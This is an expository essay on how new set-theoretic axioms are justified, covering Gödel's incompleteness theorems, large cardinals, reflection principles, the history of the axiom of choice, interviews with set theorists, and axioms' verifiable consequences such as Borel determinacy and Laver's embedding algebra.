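# Extrinsic and Inductive Justification of New Mathematical Axioms

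## Axioms, independence and two kinds of justification

Mathematical proofs start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. One list of axioms, for the theory of sets, is enough for nearly all of working mathematics. Since 1931, however, logicians have known that no such list settles every question, and the standard list leaves open some questions that mathematicians had asked long before then, including how many points there are on a line. Settling these questions takes new axioms that nobody can prove from the old ones, so anyone who proposes one must give some other kind of reason for believing it.

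### Theories, proofs and models

A theory, or formal system, is a list of axioms and rules of proof. The list may be infinite, but a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given statement is on it. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check a proof without understanding its subject. A theory is consistent if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every statement.

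A model of a theory is a structure (objects with relations among them) in which all the theory's axioms are true. The rules of proof preserve truth, so whatever the theory proves holds in every model. No structure makes a statement both true and false, so a theory with a model is consistent. If a statement holds in one model of a theory and fails in another, the theory neither proves nor refutes it, and logicians call the statement independent of the theory.

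The two most important theories here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for "the next number", addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each property expressible in its language. Under this axiom, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. ZFC is a theory of sets, and its axioms specify which sets exist, such as an infinite set and, for any set, the set of all its subsets. Mathematicians can code numbers, functions and spaces as sets, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

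### The incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems in 1931 about any theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The first, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that if T is consistent, some statement in the language of T is independent of T. The second is that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency.

The argument starts by giving every statement and every proof a code number, so that "x is a proof of y in T" becomes a relation between numbers, which T can express. A general lemma then yields a sentence G for which T proves the equivalence

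G ↔ "T does not prove G".

Suppose T proved G. That proof would be a finite object, and T would also prove that it exists. But then T would prove the negation of G, by the equivalence, and T would be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G. (Showing that T does not refute G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which Rosser removed by choosing a different sentence.)

Let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The reasoning of the last paragraph is elementary enough to formalise inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". T does not prove G, so it cannot prove Con(T) either. According to the encyclopedia entry, this result depends on expressing consistency in a natural way. With Rosser's artificial definition of provability in place of the usual one, T does prove a sentence that looks like its own consistency.

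Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, T + Con(T), which proves something that T does not. But its axioms are still mechanically recognisable, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to it as it did to T. If T + Con(T) is consistent, it does not prove Con(T + Con(T)). We can add that sentence as a further axiom and repeat the process, but no consistent theory we reach this way proves its own consistency.

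Adding the negation of Con(T) also introduces no contradiction. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), because PA does not prove Con(PA). Yet this theory proves the false statement that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1. A theory is sound when it proves only true statements. Soundness is therefore stronger than consistency, and evidence that a theory is consistent is not yet evidence that its theorems are true.

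### Independence with and without a gain in strength

In 1931 Gödel saw a less artificial way to settle these sentences. A theory of sets of natural numbers proves Con(PA), a theory of sets of those sets proves the consistency of the first theory, and so on. If consistency sentences had been the only undecided ones, mathematicians could have settled each of them by moving to the next theory.

The continuum hypothesis (CH), Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the whole real line, cannot be settled this way. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH. He built an inner model, a class of sets inside the universe that itself satisfies the axioms. The universe of sets, V, is built in stages: $V_0$ is empty, $V_{\alpha+1}$ contains all subsets of $V_\alpha$, and each limit stage collects everything from the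 earlier stages. (The indices are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ω, then ω + 1, and so on.) Gödel's inner model, L, goes through the same stages but adds at each one only the subsets that a formula can define from what is already there. L satisfies ZFC, and CH is true in it. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove CH either. He used forcing, a method of adding new sets to a model of set theory, with enough control that the result still satisfies ZFC while a chosen statement becomes true or false. Adding enough new real numbers makes CH false.

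Neither construction assumes anything beyond the consistency of ZFC, so ZFC, ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are either all consistent or all inconsistent. Logicians rank theories by consistency strength, placing T above S if the consistency of T implies that of S but not the reverse. Adding CH or its negation to ZFC does not increase its strength. Adding Con(ZFC) does, but adding ¬Con(ZFC) does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* calls the first case "no jump" and the second "single jump".

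Sentences of the second sort also turn up in ordinary mathematics. One is the statement that all projective sets of real numbers (those obtainable from simple sets by finitely many projections and complements) have a well-defined length in Lebesgue's sense. The statement is false in L, so ZFC plus its negation is consistent if ZFC is. But ZFC plus the statement itself has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal, so proving the statement independent of ZFC requires assuming the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC.

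### The ladder of large cardinals

Cardinals measure the sizes of sets. Large cardinal axioms assert that there are uncountable cardinals which, in the description of *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026), resemble the smallest infinity, the size of the set of natural numbers. The lowest rung shows the resemblance well. A cardinal κ is inaccessible if

- it is uncountable;
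- it is a strong limit: whenever λ is a cardinal below κ, so is $2^\lambda$, the number of subsets of a set of size λ;
- it is regular: no sequence of ordinals below κ, of length less than κ, climbs all the way to κ.

The set of natural numbers meets every condition except the first. If n is finite, so is $2^n$, and a finite list of finite numbers has a finite maximum.

If κ is inaccessible, the stage $V_\kappa$ is a model of ZFC. The power set axiom, which says that every set has a set of all its subsets, holds because a set in $V_\kappa$ already appears at some stage α below κ. Its subsets appear by stage α too, and the set of them appears one stage later, still below κ. The axiom of replacement is harder to verify. It says that if a rule assigns a set to each member of a given set x, the assigned sets together form a set. If x is in $V_\kappa$, it has fewer than κ members, because κ is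 a regular strong limit. The assigned sets, which are also in $V_\kappa$, therefore first appear at fewer than κ different stages. Since κ is regular, those stages have a bound below κ, so the collection is in $V_\kappa$. Because κ is uncountable, $V_\kappa$ also contains an infinite set, as the axiom of infinity requires, and the other axioms are routine to check.

So ZFC together with "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves that ZFC has a model, and hence proves Con(ZFC). By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC (if consistent) does not prove that an inaccessible exists. ZFC does prove that if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with CH added. There is no hope of a similar proof for an inaccessible, because the larger theory proves Con(ZFC) and could then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

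ZFC already includes steps of this kind. *A free two-generated left distributive algebra of elementary embeddings* (2025) points out that the axiom of infinity implies the consistency of the other axioms, since it yields the stage $V_\omega$, where all of them hold. Anyone who accepts an infinite set has therefore already accepted one increase in strength that the weaker theory could not justify.

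The stronger large cardinal axioms use elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding $j : V \to M$ sends each set to a set in an inner model $M$ so that a statement is true of given sets in $V$ exactly when it is true of their images in $M$. If $j$ moves any set, it moves some ordinal, and the least such ordinal is called its critical point. The main axioms are listed below, from weakest to strongest.

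| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Inaccessible | A cardinal κ as defined above exists |
| Mahlo | There is a regular κ such that every closed, unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains an inaccessible |
| Measurable | Some κ is the critical point of an embedding of V into an inner model M |
| Woodin | There is an inaccessible κ such that, for every subset A of $V_\kappa$, some smaller cardinal is the critical point of embeddings that preserve A, and whose M agrees with V, up to any chosen height below κ |
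| Supercompact | There is a κ which, for every length γ, is the critical point of an embedding whose M contains all γ-long sequences of its own members |
| Rank into rank | For some λ, the stage $V_{\lambda+1}$ has an elementary embedding into itself that is not the identity |

A short argument shows why a measurable cardinal sits so far above an inaccessible one. Suppose κ is the critical point of j, and take for granted that κ is inaccessible. M contains all subsets of $V_\kappa$, so κ is also inaccessible in M. Since j(κ) is greater than κ, it is true in M that some inaccessible lies below j(κ). By elementarity, some inaccessible lies below κ in V. The same argument yields many inaccessibles below κ and then shows that κ is Mahlo. Requiring more agreement between M and V gives the stronger axioms. Kenneth Kunen proved that full agreement, M = V, contradicts the axiom of choice. His proof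 also rules out an embedding of $V_{\lambda+2}$ into itself, which is one stage above the last row of the table.

Dana Scott proved in 1961 that a measurable cardinal is incompatible with "V = L", the claim that L contains every set. Inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals are compatible with it, and set theorists call such cardinals small. Gödel had wondered in 1946 whether large cardinals might settle every statement of set theory, but Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay later used forcing to show that the known large cardinal axioms do not settle CH.

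### Unfolding a concept, or succeeding

Philosophers still discuss new axioms in terms that come from Gödel's *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), which he expanded in 1964. His *Collected Works Volume II* prints both versions. Sixteen years before Cohen's proof, Gödel expected CH to be independent of the accepted axioms. He did not think this would settle the question, because if the axioms describe a definite reality, CH is true or false there, and its independence means only that the description is incomplete.

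He proposed two ways to complete it. One, intrinsic justification, starts from what philosophers now call the iterative concept of set, on which a set is anything obtained from given objects by applying the operation "set of" repeatedly, in stages. He wrote that this concept "suggests their extension by new axioms", because any place where the process seems to stop can be the start of further stages. In 1964 he wrote that axioms asserting that inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals exist "only unfold the content of the concept of set".

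The other way, extrinsic justification, is open even to an axiom with "no intrinsic necessity at all". Mathematicians judge the axiom inductively by its success, meaning its fruitfulness in consequences, above all those they can also prove without it. Gödel thought an axiom with enough of these consequences would deserve acceptance "at least in the same sense as any well-established physical theory". In 1947 he wrote that studying an axiom's success could yield "a decision" about its truth, and in 1964 he changed this to "a probable decision". The word "probable" implies that this kind of support comes in degrees and that later findings can take it away.

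Philosophers disagree about which kind of justification is fundamental. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020) describe the positions in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*. Penelope Maddy holds that the fundamental justification is all extrinsic, and that appeals to the concept of set are useful only as far as they lead to good mathematics. Mary Tiles finds this circular, since set theory is supposed to be the foundation for the results that would be used to justify it. William Tait objects that an axiom's success is irrelevant to its truth. Points at infinity, for example, are useful in geometry, but nobody concludes that Euclidean space contains them.

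Barton and colleagues doubt that the distinction is sharp. When two people flatly disagree about what follows from a concept, there is no agreed way to tell who is right. The iterative concept also reached its full form only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, decades after the axioms it now supports. Their second objection seems more damaging. If set theorists settled on a concept partly because it fitted axioms they already used, the fit is weaker evidence for those axioms than it looks.

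### How far the concept of set reaches

If intrinsic justification is sound, though, the best candidates for axioms it supports are reflection principles. (Logicians also use this name for certain principles about the soundness of theories, which are different.) The idea is that V is too vast for any description to single it out, so any statement true of V is already true of some stage $V_\alpha$. For statements only about sets, this is a theorem of ordinary set theory. Reflecting statements about arbitrary classes of sets gives stronger axioms. For example, "The ordinals taken together behave like an inaccessible cardinal" is true of V, and reflecting it gives a stage $V_\kappa$ with κ inaccessible. The same statement with "and there is an inaccessible below" added is now true of V too, so one can reflect again, and in this way reach the Mahlo cardinals and somewhat beyond. Gödel believed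 that every axiom of infinity should ultimately follow from the indefinability of V.

Koellner (2008), in *On Reflection Principles*, tested that belief and found a gap that reflection does not seem to cross. Problems begin with statements that mention collections of classes. Let A be the collection of all proper initial segments of the ordinals. In V, every member of A is bounded. Reflecting this statement to $V_\beta$ replaces each member of A with its part inside $V_\beta$, so any segment longer than β becomes β itself, which is unbounded in $V_\beta$. The reflected statement is therefore false at every stage, and this form of reflection is inconsistent. The example goes back to William Reinhardt.

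Tait had proposed to avoid the inconsistency by forbidding certain negative statements. Koellner showed that the repaired principles are consistent when "for all" ranges only over sets and classes, provided that a cardinal called κ(ω) exists. They are inconsistent when "for all" ranges over arbitrary collections of classes. Koellner also tried finer restrictions and found the same split. κ(ω) is the first Erdős cardinal, the least κ such that, however one colours its finite subsets with two colours, some infinite subset has all its pairs of one colour, all its triples of one colour, and so on. It is well below a measurable cardinal and compatible with V = L, so the consistent principles do not even refute V = L, let alone yield Woodin or supercompact cardinals.

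Koellner does not claim that this is a theorem about every possible reflection principle, because nobody has an exact definition of the notion. He challenges others to find a strong reflection principle that the iterative concept justifies and that goes past κ(ω). Some think a richer concept will justify such a principle. *Absolute Infinity* (2013) argues that on Cantor's view of the universe one can formulate reflection principles that make strong axioms of infinity intrinsically plausible. But calling an axiom plausible is a weaker claim than calling it justified, and Cantor's view adds something to the iterative concept.

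Others think Koellner's starting point was already generous. Reflecting statements about arbitrary classes treats V as a finished whole with a definite collection of subclasses, but on the iterative concept the stages never finish. For that reason, Bagaria and Ternullo (2023), in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection*, conclude that the iterative concept alone does not justify even an inaccessible cardinal. They defend a different family of principles that yields far more, but its justification also requires more than the iterative concept.

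The estimates therefore range from nothing to somewhere below κ(ω), unless one enlarges the concept of set. Opinion on the axioms themselves divides at roughly the same point. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) counts the small large cardinals as well justified, on intrinsic and extrinsic grounds together, and the case for very large ones as unsettled. Tait was trying to unfold the concept of set, but a broad class of the reflection principles he considered turned out to be inconsistent. Koellner takes that result as a reason not to place too much confidence in the security of intrinsic justifications.

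So most of the support for measurable cardinals and everything above them has to be extrinsic. Koellner illustrates this kind of support with the arithmetical statement that set theory without the axiom of choice remains consistent when one adds the axiom of determinacy, which is a claim about winning strategies in infinite games. Nothing in the concept of a natural number supports or undermines the statement. Koellner accepts it because of a network of theorems about large cardinals and games.

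## How axioms have been accepted in practice

Mathematicians spent decades arguing over the axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, which some of them defended by its usefulness. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom isn't needed for finitely many sets, or for infinitely many when a rule can make the selection. Bertrand Russell gave the example of infinitely many pairs of boots, where the rule is to pick every left boot. There is no such rule for pairs of socks, but the axiom guarantees that a selection still exists.

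### Zermelo's axiom and its critics

Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each non-empty subset has a first member. Cantor had called this well-ordering principle a law of thought in 1883, but Maddy (1988) reports in *Believing the Axioms. I* that other mathematicians did not find it obvious and that by 1895 Cantor himself thought it needed a proof.

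Zermelo's proof starts with a function that picks one member from every non-empty subset of a set M. The member it picks from M comes first, the member it picks from the remainder comes second, and so on past all the finite stages. Of any two orderings built this way, one is always a beginning of the other, so they all fit together into a single ordering. This ordering contains every member of M, because if it left any out, the function would supply a next one. The proof gives no way to describe the ordering when M is the set of real numbers, and many critics objected because they did not accept that a selection exists when nobody can say what it is.

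Zermelo replied in 1908 with two arguments. The first was that Cantor, Richard Dedekind and others had relied on the axiom for years without stating it, which he thought only its self-evidence could explain. The second was that science needed the axiom, and he listed seven results that he believed nobody could prove without it. One was that a union of countably many countable sets is countable. A set is countable if its members can be put in a single list, finite or infinite. Each of the sets has such a list, but to merge the lists one must first choose a list for every set, and there may be no rule for choosing.

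Maddy notes that the French analysts René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, who were among the severest opponents of the axiom of choice, had used it without noticing. Lebesgue needed it for his theory of length, in which a countable set has length zero, and so does a union of countably many sets of length zero. In 1963 Solomon Feferman and Azriel Lévy found a model of set theory without choice in which the whole real line is a union of countably many countable sets, so Lebesgue's theory breaks down in that model.

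Unnoticed use is good evidence that mathematicians find a principle natural, but a natural principle can still be false. Mathematicians had found it just as natural to assume that every property determines a set, which Russell refuted in 1901. The property of not being a member of oneself determines no set, because such a set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. Zermelo's argument that mathematics needed the axiom of choice proved more persuasive. Bartel van der Waerden used the axiom throughout his *Modern Algebra* of 1930, but Dutch colleagues talked him into removing it from the second edition. Other algebraists protested so strongly at the resulting omissions that he restored it in the third.

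### An unwelcome consequence and a consistency proof

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and move them rigidly to form two balls of the original size. The main step, which concerns the ball's surface, uses two rotations, a and b, chosen so that a sequence of a, b and their inverses returns every point to where it started only if some step undoes the one just before it. The proof puts two points in the same class if some sequence carries one to the other, and uses the axiom to select one point from each class. Apart from countably many exceptions, which need separate treatment, every point of the sphere comes from exactly one selected point by exactly one sequence in which no step undoes the one just before it.

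We sort the points into pieces A, A′, B and B′ according to whether the last rotation in their sequence is a, a⁻¹, b or b⁻¹. If we undo the rotation a on piece A, we get every point except those in A′, because a sequence that ends in a can have anything before that step except a⁻¹. So A, after one rotation, forms a whole sphere with A′, and B and B′ form another in the same way. Extending the pieces inwards, with a small repair at the centre, gives two solid balls.

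The theorem does not contradict the theory of volume, because some of the pieces are so scattered that they cannot be assigned a volume. It still conflicts with what most people expect of solid objects, and a critic can reasonably count it against the axiom. But set theory without choice also allows odd possibilities. Karagila points out in *On the Partition Principle* that if every set of real numbers has a length in Lebesgue's sense, then some set can be divided into more parts than it has members.

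The critics could also suspect that choice led to a contradiction. In 1938 Gödel answered this with the inner model L, which is built in stages. If the sets in the earlier stages are already well-ordered, the new sets at the next stage can be ordered by their defining formulas and the earlier sets those formulas refer to. This produces a single well-ordering of everything in L, so a choice function can take the first member of each nonempty set. Gödel's proof used only ZF, which is ZFC without choice, so if ZF is consistent, ZFC is too.

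Gödel's proof of the relative consistency of the axiom of choice came after algebraists had begun to depend on the axiom, so it cannot explain why they adopted it. A consistency proof was also not enough to win acceptance. The constructible universe, L, gives an equally good one for V = L, the statement that every set is constructible. Gödel called this statement a natural completion of the axioms in 1938, but he had turned against it by 1944, and Maddy found that many later set theorists had too. One of their reasons was that V = L implies that a fairly simple definition gives a well-ordering of the real numbers, which they thought implausible.

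The axiom of choice is now so common that it is hard to avoid. Van Vels, Diamond and Buzzard (2026) discussed how to prove in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, that the well-ordering theorem implies choice. Buzzard saw a difficulty in even stating this, because Lean's core and its main library use choice everywhere.

### Believing premises because of their conclusions

Russell described this way of supporting axioms in a 1907 lecture, *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*. People were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 before logicians deduced it from axioms of logic, and the axioms gain credibility because they imply it. Russell compared this to how a physicist supports a law by observing what it predicts. Axioms supported this way remain less than certain, because different premises might yield the same conclusions.

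In 1910 Russell and Alfred North Whitehead defended their axiom of reducibility on inductive grounds. They needed this technical assumption to recover ordinary analysis in *Principia Mathematica*. By the second edition, in 1925, Russell was no longer content with an axiom whose only justification was that it led to the desired results.

The method works best when people have some independent reason to believe the conclusions, as they do with 2 + 2 = 4, which nobody needs set theory to be sure of. The theorem on countable unions is a fairly similar case, since analysts had taken it for granted. But the axiom of choice also implies that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build all the others in exactly one way. For many infinite-dimensional spaces nobody can describe a basis, and mathematicians believe one exists because they accept choice. The protest to van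 der Waerden therefore shows mainly that algebraists found the axiom useful, and Tait's objection that usefulness is no sign of truth still applies.

### Consequences that give the axiom back

Some consequences of the axiom of choice also imply it. If every set has a well-ordering, one can choose a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets by well-ordering their union and taking the first member of each set. Zorn's lemma, the form that algebraists usually prefer, also implies choice. In a partial ordering, some pairs of members may not be comparable, and a chain is a part of the ordering in which every pair is comparable. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain has an upper bound, the ordering has a maximal member, which is one with nothing above it.

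Zorn's lemma implies the axiom of choice. Given a collection of nonempty sets, consider the functions that choose an element from each of some or all of the sets, and place one function above another if it extends it. The functions in a chain combine into a single function of the same kind, which is an upper bound for the chain, so Zorn's lemma gives a maximal function. This function must choose from every set, because otherwise one more choice would extend it.

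A recovery theorem derives an axiom from its good consequences. The well-ordering theorem implies the axiom of choice, for example, so anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept the axiom, and anyone who doubts the axiom has no grounds for thinking the theorem safer. Intuition is a poor guide to such equivalences. Jerry Bona is credited with the joke that the axiom of choice is obviously true, the well-ordering theorem is obviously false, and nobody can tell about Zorn's lemma, although all three are equivalent.

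The partition principle says that dividing a set into parts never produces more parts than the set has members. The axiom of choice implies this, since one can pick a member from each part, and different parts get different members. Karagila recounts that Felix Bernstein relied on the principle in 1901 and that Beppo Levi stated it in 1902 to point out the gap in Bernstein's proof. One of Zermelo's reasons for accepting choice was that it proves the principle. Russell claimed that the principle implies choice, but he did not prove it. The obstacle is that the principle guarantees a way to match the parts with different members of the set, but not that each part is matched with a member it contains.

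The Partition Principle implies a good deal of the axiom of choice. David Pincus showed that it yields a choice function for any collection of sets that can be indexed by ordinals. It also implies that some set of real numbers has no length, so a critic of the axiom could not avoid such sets by accepting only the principle. For more than a century nobody knew whether the principle implied the full axiom. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it does not. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists the proof among the results announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Asaf Karagila (2026) complained that the preprint was too unclear for a specialist to follow, although OpenAI had also supplied a version in Lean.

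A mathematician can therefore find the partition principle obvious and reject the axiom of choice without contradicting herself. The principle may still support the axiom, but only in the way that an observation supports a physical law that goes beyond it.

### Set theorists' rules of thumb

Other axioms of ZFC besides choice were also defended partly on extrinsic grounds. Maddy surveyed the arguments that set theorists had published for the axioms, giving most weight to the Cabal seminar, a group working on large cardinals and infinite games. Besides appeals to consequences, she found several rules of thumb, which are ideas about sets that are too vague to be axioms.

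| Rule of thumb | Idea | An argument that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of size | Contradictions come from collections that are too large | Replacement is safe, because the new set has no more members than the old one |
| Iterative conception | Sets appear in stages, after their members | Any two sets form a pair at the stage after both have appeared |
| Cantorian finitism | Infinite sets are like finite ones | Finite sets have power sets, so infinite sets do too |
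| One step back from disaster | Weaken a contradictory principle only as far as necessary | A property need not determine a set, but it does pick out a subset of any given set |
| Maximize | The universe of sets is as rich as possible | V = L is too restrictive |

None of these rules is safe to follow everywhere. Cantorian finitism has to fail somewhere, since an infinite set can be the same size as a proper subset of itself and a finite set cannot. The rules also differ in what they support. Limitation of size leads directly to replacement, while the iterative conception yields it only with a similar assumption about the stages. George Boolos instead accepted replacement because it had many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones.

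Maddy concludes that ZFC has no special standing, because its axioms rest on the same mixture of intuition, rules of thumb and consequences as the newer candidates, and textbooks favor them by historical accident. This is a problem for anyone who accepts all of ZFC but rejects extrinsic arguments in principle. A defender of intrinsic justification can reply that the reasons that first persuaded people of an axiom need not be the best ones, and that someone may later find a better argument from the concept of set. Historians can document why people first accepted an axiom, but whether a better argument exists is a philosophical question.

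### Interviews with 28 set theorists

Published arguments about axioms come mostly from people who care enough about them to write about them. In *The hidden use of new axioms*, the philosopher Deborah Kant (2023) instead reports interviews with set theorists from all the main research areas of the field. Between 2017 and 2019 she interviewed 28 of the 45 she invited. She estimates from an online list of set theorists' homepages that the 28 make up about 8% of the field. Fifteen worked in Europe, eleven in the United States and two elsewhere. All held, or had held, permanent professorships, and Kant acknowledges that the sample leaves out the younger generation.

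Towards the end of each interview, Kant asked for an opinion on the search for new axioms, which some set theorists pursue and others consider pointless. She classed eleven interviewees as absolutists, who think that ZFC is incomplete and that there are correct axioms still to find. Another eleven were pluralists, who are content with ZFC and see no need to choose among its incompatible extensions. The other six interviews did not clearly fit either group. *The Multiverse View and Set-Theoretic Practice* (Kant 2025) quotes one pluralist who enjoys the freedom of a world that is not fixed, and an absolutist who finds most consistency results "a game".

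Twenty-three of the 28 interviewees said that they use large cardinal axioms in their research. Only five do not, so at least six of the eleven pluralists do. Using an axiom therefore does not require believing that it is true. A pluralist can study what follows from a measurable cardinal, or use one to find a proof and then remove it, without thinking that such a cardinal exists. Kant found that most of the absolutists do believe in large cardinals. Even users can be uneasy about them. One interviewee called each use of a measurable or supercompact cardinal "a big jump in faith", and another avoided them in published work because mathematicians outside set theory disapprove.

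A third attitude is believing that an axiom is consistent. The interviewees did not disagree about this, and none voiced any doubt that the large cardinal axioms are consistent. Consistency matters to pluralists as much as to absolutists, because an inconsistent axiom is useless even as a guide. Believing an axiom consistent is weaker than believing it true, since many set theorists reject V = L while knowing that it is consistent if ZFC is.

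Agreement among experts is some evidence, since they are the most likely to have noticed a problem. But 28 agreeing opinions are weaker evidence when they aren't independent. In a field of fewer than 400 people, most have studied the same theorems and learned from one another, so they may share any mistake in those arguments, and people who distrust large cardinals have less reason to build a career on them. Kant also noticed that the interviewees' confidence did not closely follow the evidence they cited. They gave the construction of inner models as the most important evidence that large cardinals are consistent, yet they seemed no less sure of supercompact cardinals, for which nobody has constructed an inner model.

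## Consequences that can be checked without the new axiom

Set theorists' confidence in large cardinals would count for more if the axioms had passed tests that they could have failed. In 1947 Gödel described one such test, which is whether a new axiom has verifiable consequences. These are results that mathematicians can also prove without the axiom, but whose proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it. Ideally the axiom also condenses many separate proofs into one.

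Gödel's example was the real numbers. Number theorists often use them to prove theorems about whole numbers and later find proofs that avoid them. Gödel thought this had verified the axioms for the real numbers "to some extent". The prime number theorem, which says that there are roughly n/log n primes up to n, became a famous case just after he wrote. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin had proved it with complex analysis in 1896, and in 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that doesn't use complex analysis.

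### Hidden use

Kant found that set theorists sometimes use new axioms in ways that readers of their papers never see, which she calls hidden use. Suppose a set theorist expects ZFC to settle a statement S but doesn't know which way. They first prove S from ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom. If the axiom is consistent with ZFC, then ZFC cannot refute S, so they know to aim for a proof of S. They then try to remove the axiom from the proof.

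Knowing whether to prove or refute a statement saves a lot of work. One interviewee described the alternative, trying to prove it on even days of the month and refute it on odd days, as the "Magidor strategy", after the set theorist Menachem Magidor. Another sometimes assumes Martin's axiom, which supplies objects that meet uncountably many requirements at once, and then notices that the proof needed only countably many, which ZFC can handle by itself.

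The published proof doesn't mention the axiom, so Kant looked for cases where the earlier proof was also published. One concerns Cichoń's diagram, which compares several infinite cardinals between the smallest uncountable size and the size of the real line. ZFC proves that two of them are equal to others in the diagram. In 2019 Martin Goldstern, Jakob Kellner and Saharon Shelah used four compact cardinals, which are much stronger than measurable ones, to show that all the rest can differ at the same time. They wrote that the large cardinals were probably unnecessary, and in a paper published in 2022 they and Diego Mejía proved the result without them.

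### Borel determinacy

Kant's other case is about infinite games. Two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever. Player I wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set A, and otherwise player II wins. The game is determined if one player has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does.

In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart asked how complicated A must be for the game not to be determined. They proved that open games, in which any win for player I is certain after finitely many moves, are determined. If player I has no winning strategy at the start, player II can always move so that player I still has none. Player I then never reaches a position where the win is certain, so player II wins.

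The Borel sets are those one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. They all belong to the larger class of analytic sets, which are the projections of Borel sets. In 1970 Donald Martin used a measurable cardinal κ to prove that every game on an analytic set is determined. His idea was to convert the game into an open one:

- In the new game, player II must also name ordinals below κ, as evidence that the sequence will stay outside A. Any fault in the evidence shows up at a finite stage, so the new game is open and one player has a winning strategy.
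- If that player is player II, she can follow the same strategy in the original game and leave out the ordinals.
- If it is player I, his replies may depend on ordinals that he won't see in the original game. But κ is so large that it has an uncountable subset H for which his replies don't depend on which ordinals player II takes from it. He can therefore play those replies without seeing any ordinals. If he lost, player II could have found faultless evidence in H and beaten his strategy in the new game, which is impossible.

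Martin's theorem covered all Borel games, but nobody knew whether proving their determinacy required a measurable cardinal. Harvey Friedman showed at about the same time that ZFC without the axiom of replacement doesn't prove Borel determinacy. Martin told Kant that after learning of this result, he mainly tried to find a proof in ZFC and spent little time trying to show that there was none. He published the proof in 1975.

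Mathematicians had therefore used a measurable cardinal to get the right answer five years before they proved it in ZFC. The existence of a measurable cardinal also implies that all analytic games are determined, which cannot be proved in ZFC if ZFC is consistent. In 1978 Leo Harrington proved that if all analytic games are determined, then there is a set of natural numbers, called 0♯, whose existence contradicts V = L, and ZFC cannot refute V = L if it is consistent.

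Martin had tested determinacy earlier, hoping it would fail. Two sets of natural numbers have the same Turing degree if a computer with access to either one could compute the other. A cone consists of all the degrees from which one can compute some given degree. In 1968 Martin proved from the axiom of determinacy that, for every set of degrees, either the set or its complement contains a cone. In his game, player I wins if the sequence the two players produce has a degree in the set. Suppose player I follows a winning strategy, and player II plays any sequence x from which one can compute that strategy. The combined sequence then has the same degree as x, so the degree of x is in the set. The set therefore contains the cone of all degrees from which one can compute the strategy. Similarly, if player II has a winning strategy, the complement contains a cone.

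Martin had worked on computability for five years and knew many sets of degrees, so he expected one of them to contradict the lemma. Each time he checked one, ZFC proved what the lemma predicted. He later described this as prediction and confirmation. The full axiom of determinacy contradicts the axiom of choice, so he counted the result in favour of weaker versions such as projective determinacy. The result is less impressive in light of his 1975 theorem, which implies that ZFC proves the lemma for all Borel sets of degrees. Any Borel examples he tried would therefore have agreed with the lemma whether or not projective determinacy is true.

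### Laver's algebra of embeddings

Richard Laver derived two predictions about elementary algebra from I3, an axiom far stronger than the existence of a measurable cardinal. I3 says that some stage $V_\lambda$ has an elementary embedding into itself that is not the identity. It is slightly weaker than the rank-into-rank axiom at the top of the large cardinal hierarchy. Mathematicians have since proved one of the predictions in ZFC, but the other is still open.

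Two such embeddings j and k can be combined. k is too large to be a member of $V_\lambda$, but its restrictions to earlier stages are members, so j can act on each of them. The results fit together into a new embedding, j[k]. Because j preserves relations, it turns "k applied to l" into "j[k] applied to j[l]", which gives the equation

j[k[l]] = j[k][j[l]].

The embeddings therefore obey the left self-distributive law, x(yz) = (xy)(xz). The word problem for this law is to find a method of deciding whether it makes two given expressions equal. Dehornoy (2005), in *Elementary embeddings and algebra*, describes such a method for expressions in one letter. One lists everything that each expression can become under the law. Eventually either the same expression appears on both lists, in which case the original two are equal, or an expression on one list is the left-hand beginning of an expression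 on the other. In the second case the original two are unequal, provided that the law never makes an expression equal to a proper beginning of itself.

Laver proved this proviso in 1989 from I3. If the law forced such an equation, the equation would also hold for embeddings, and he showed that it never does. So anyone who wanted to be sure that a simple algorithm gave correct answers had to assume that an enormous cardinal exists. In 1992 Dehornoy proved the proviso in ZFC. His proof used a group closely related to the groups that describe braids, and it led him to an ordering of braids that nobody had noticed. Larue's *On Braid Words and Irreflexivity* soon gave a shorter proof without that group.

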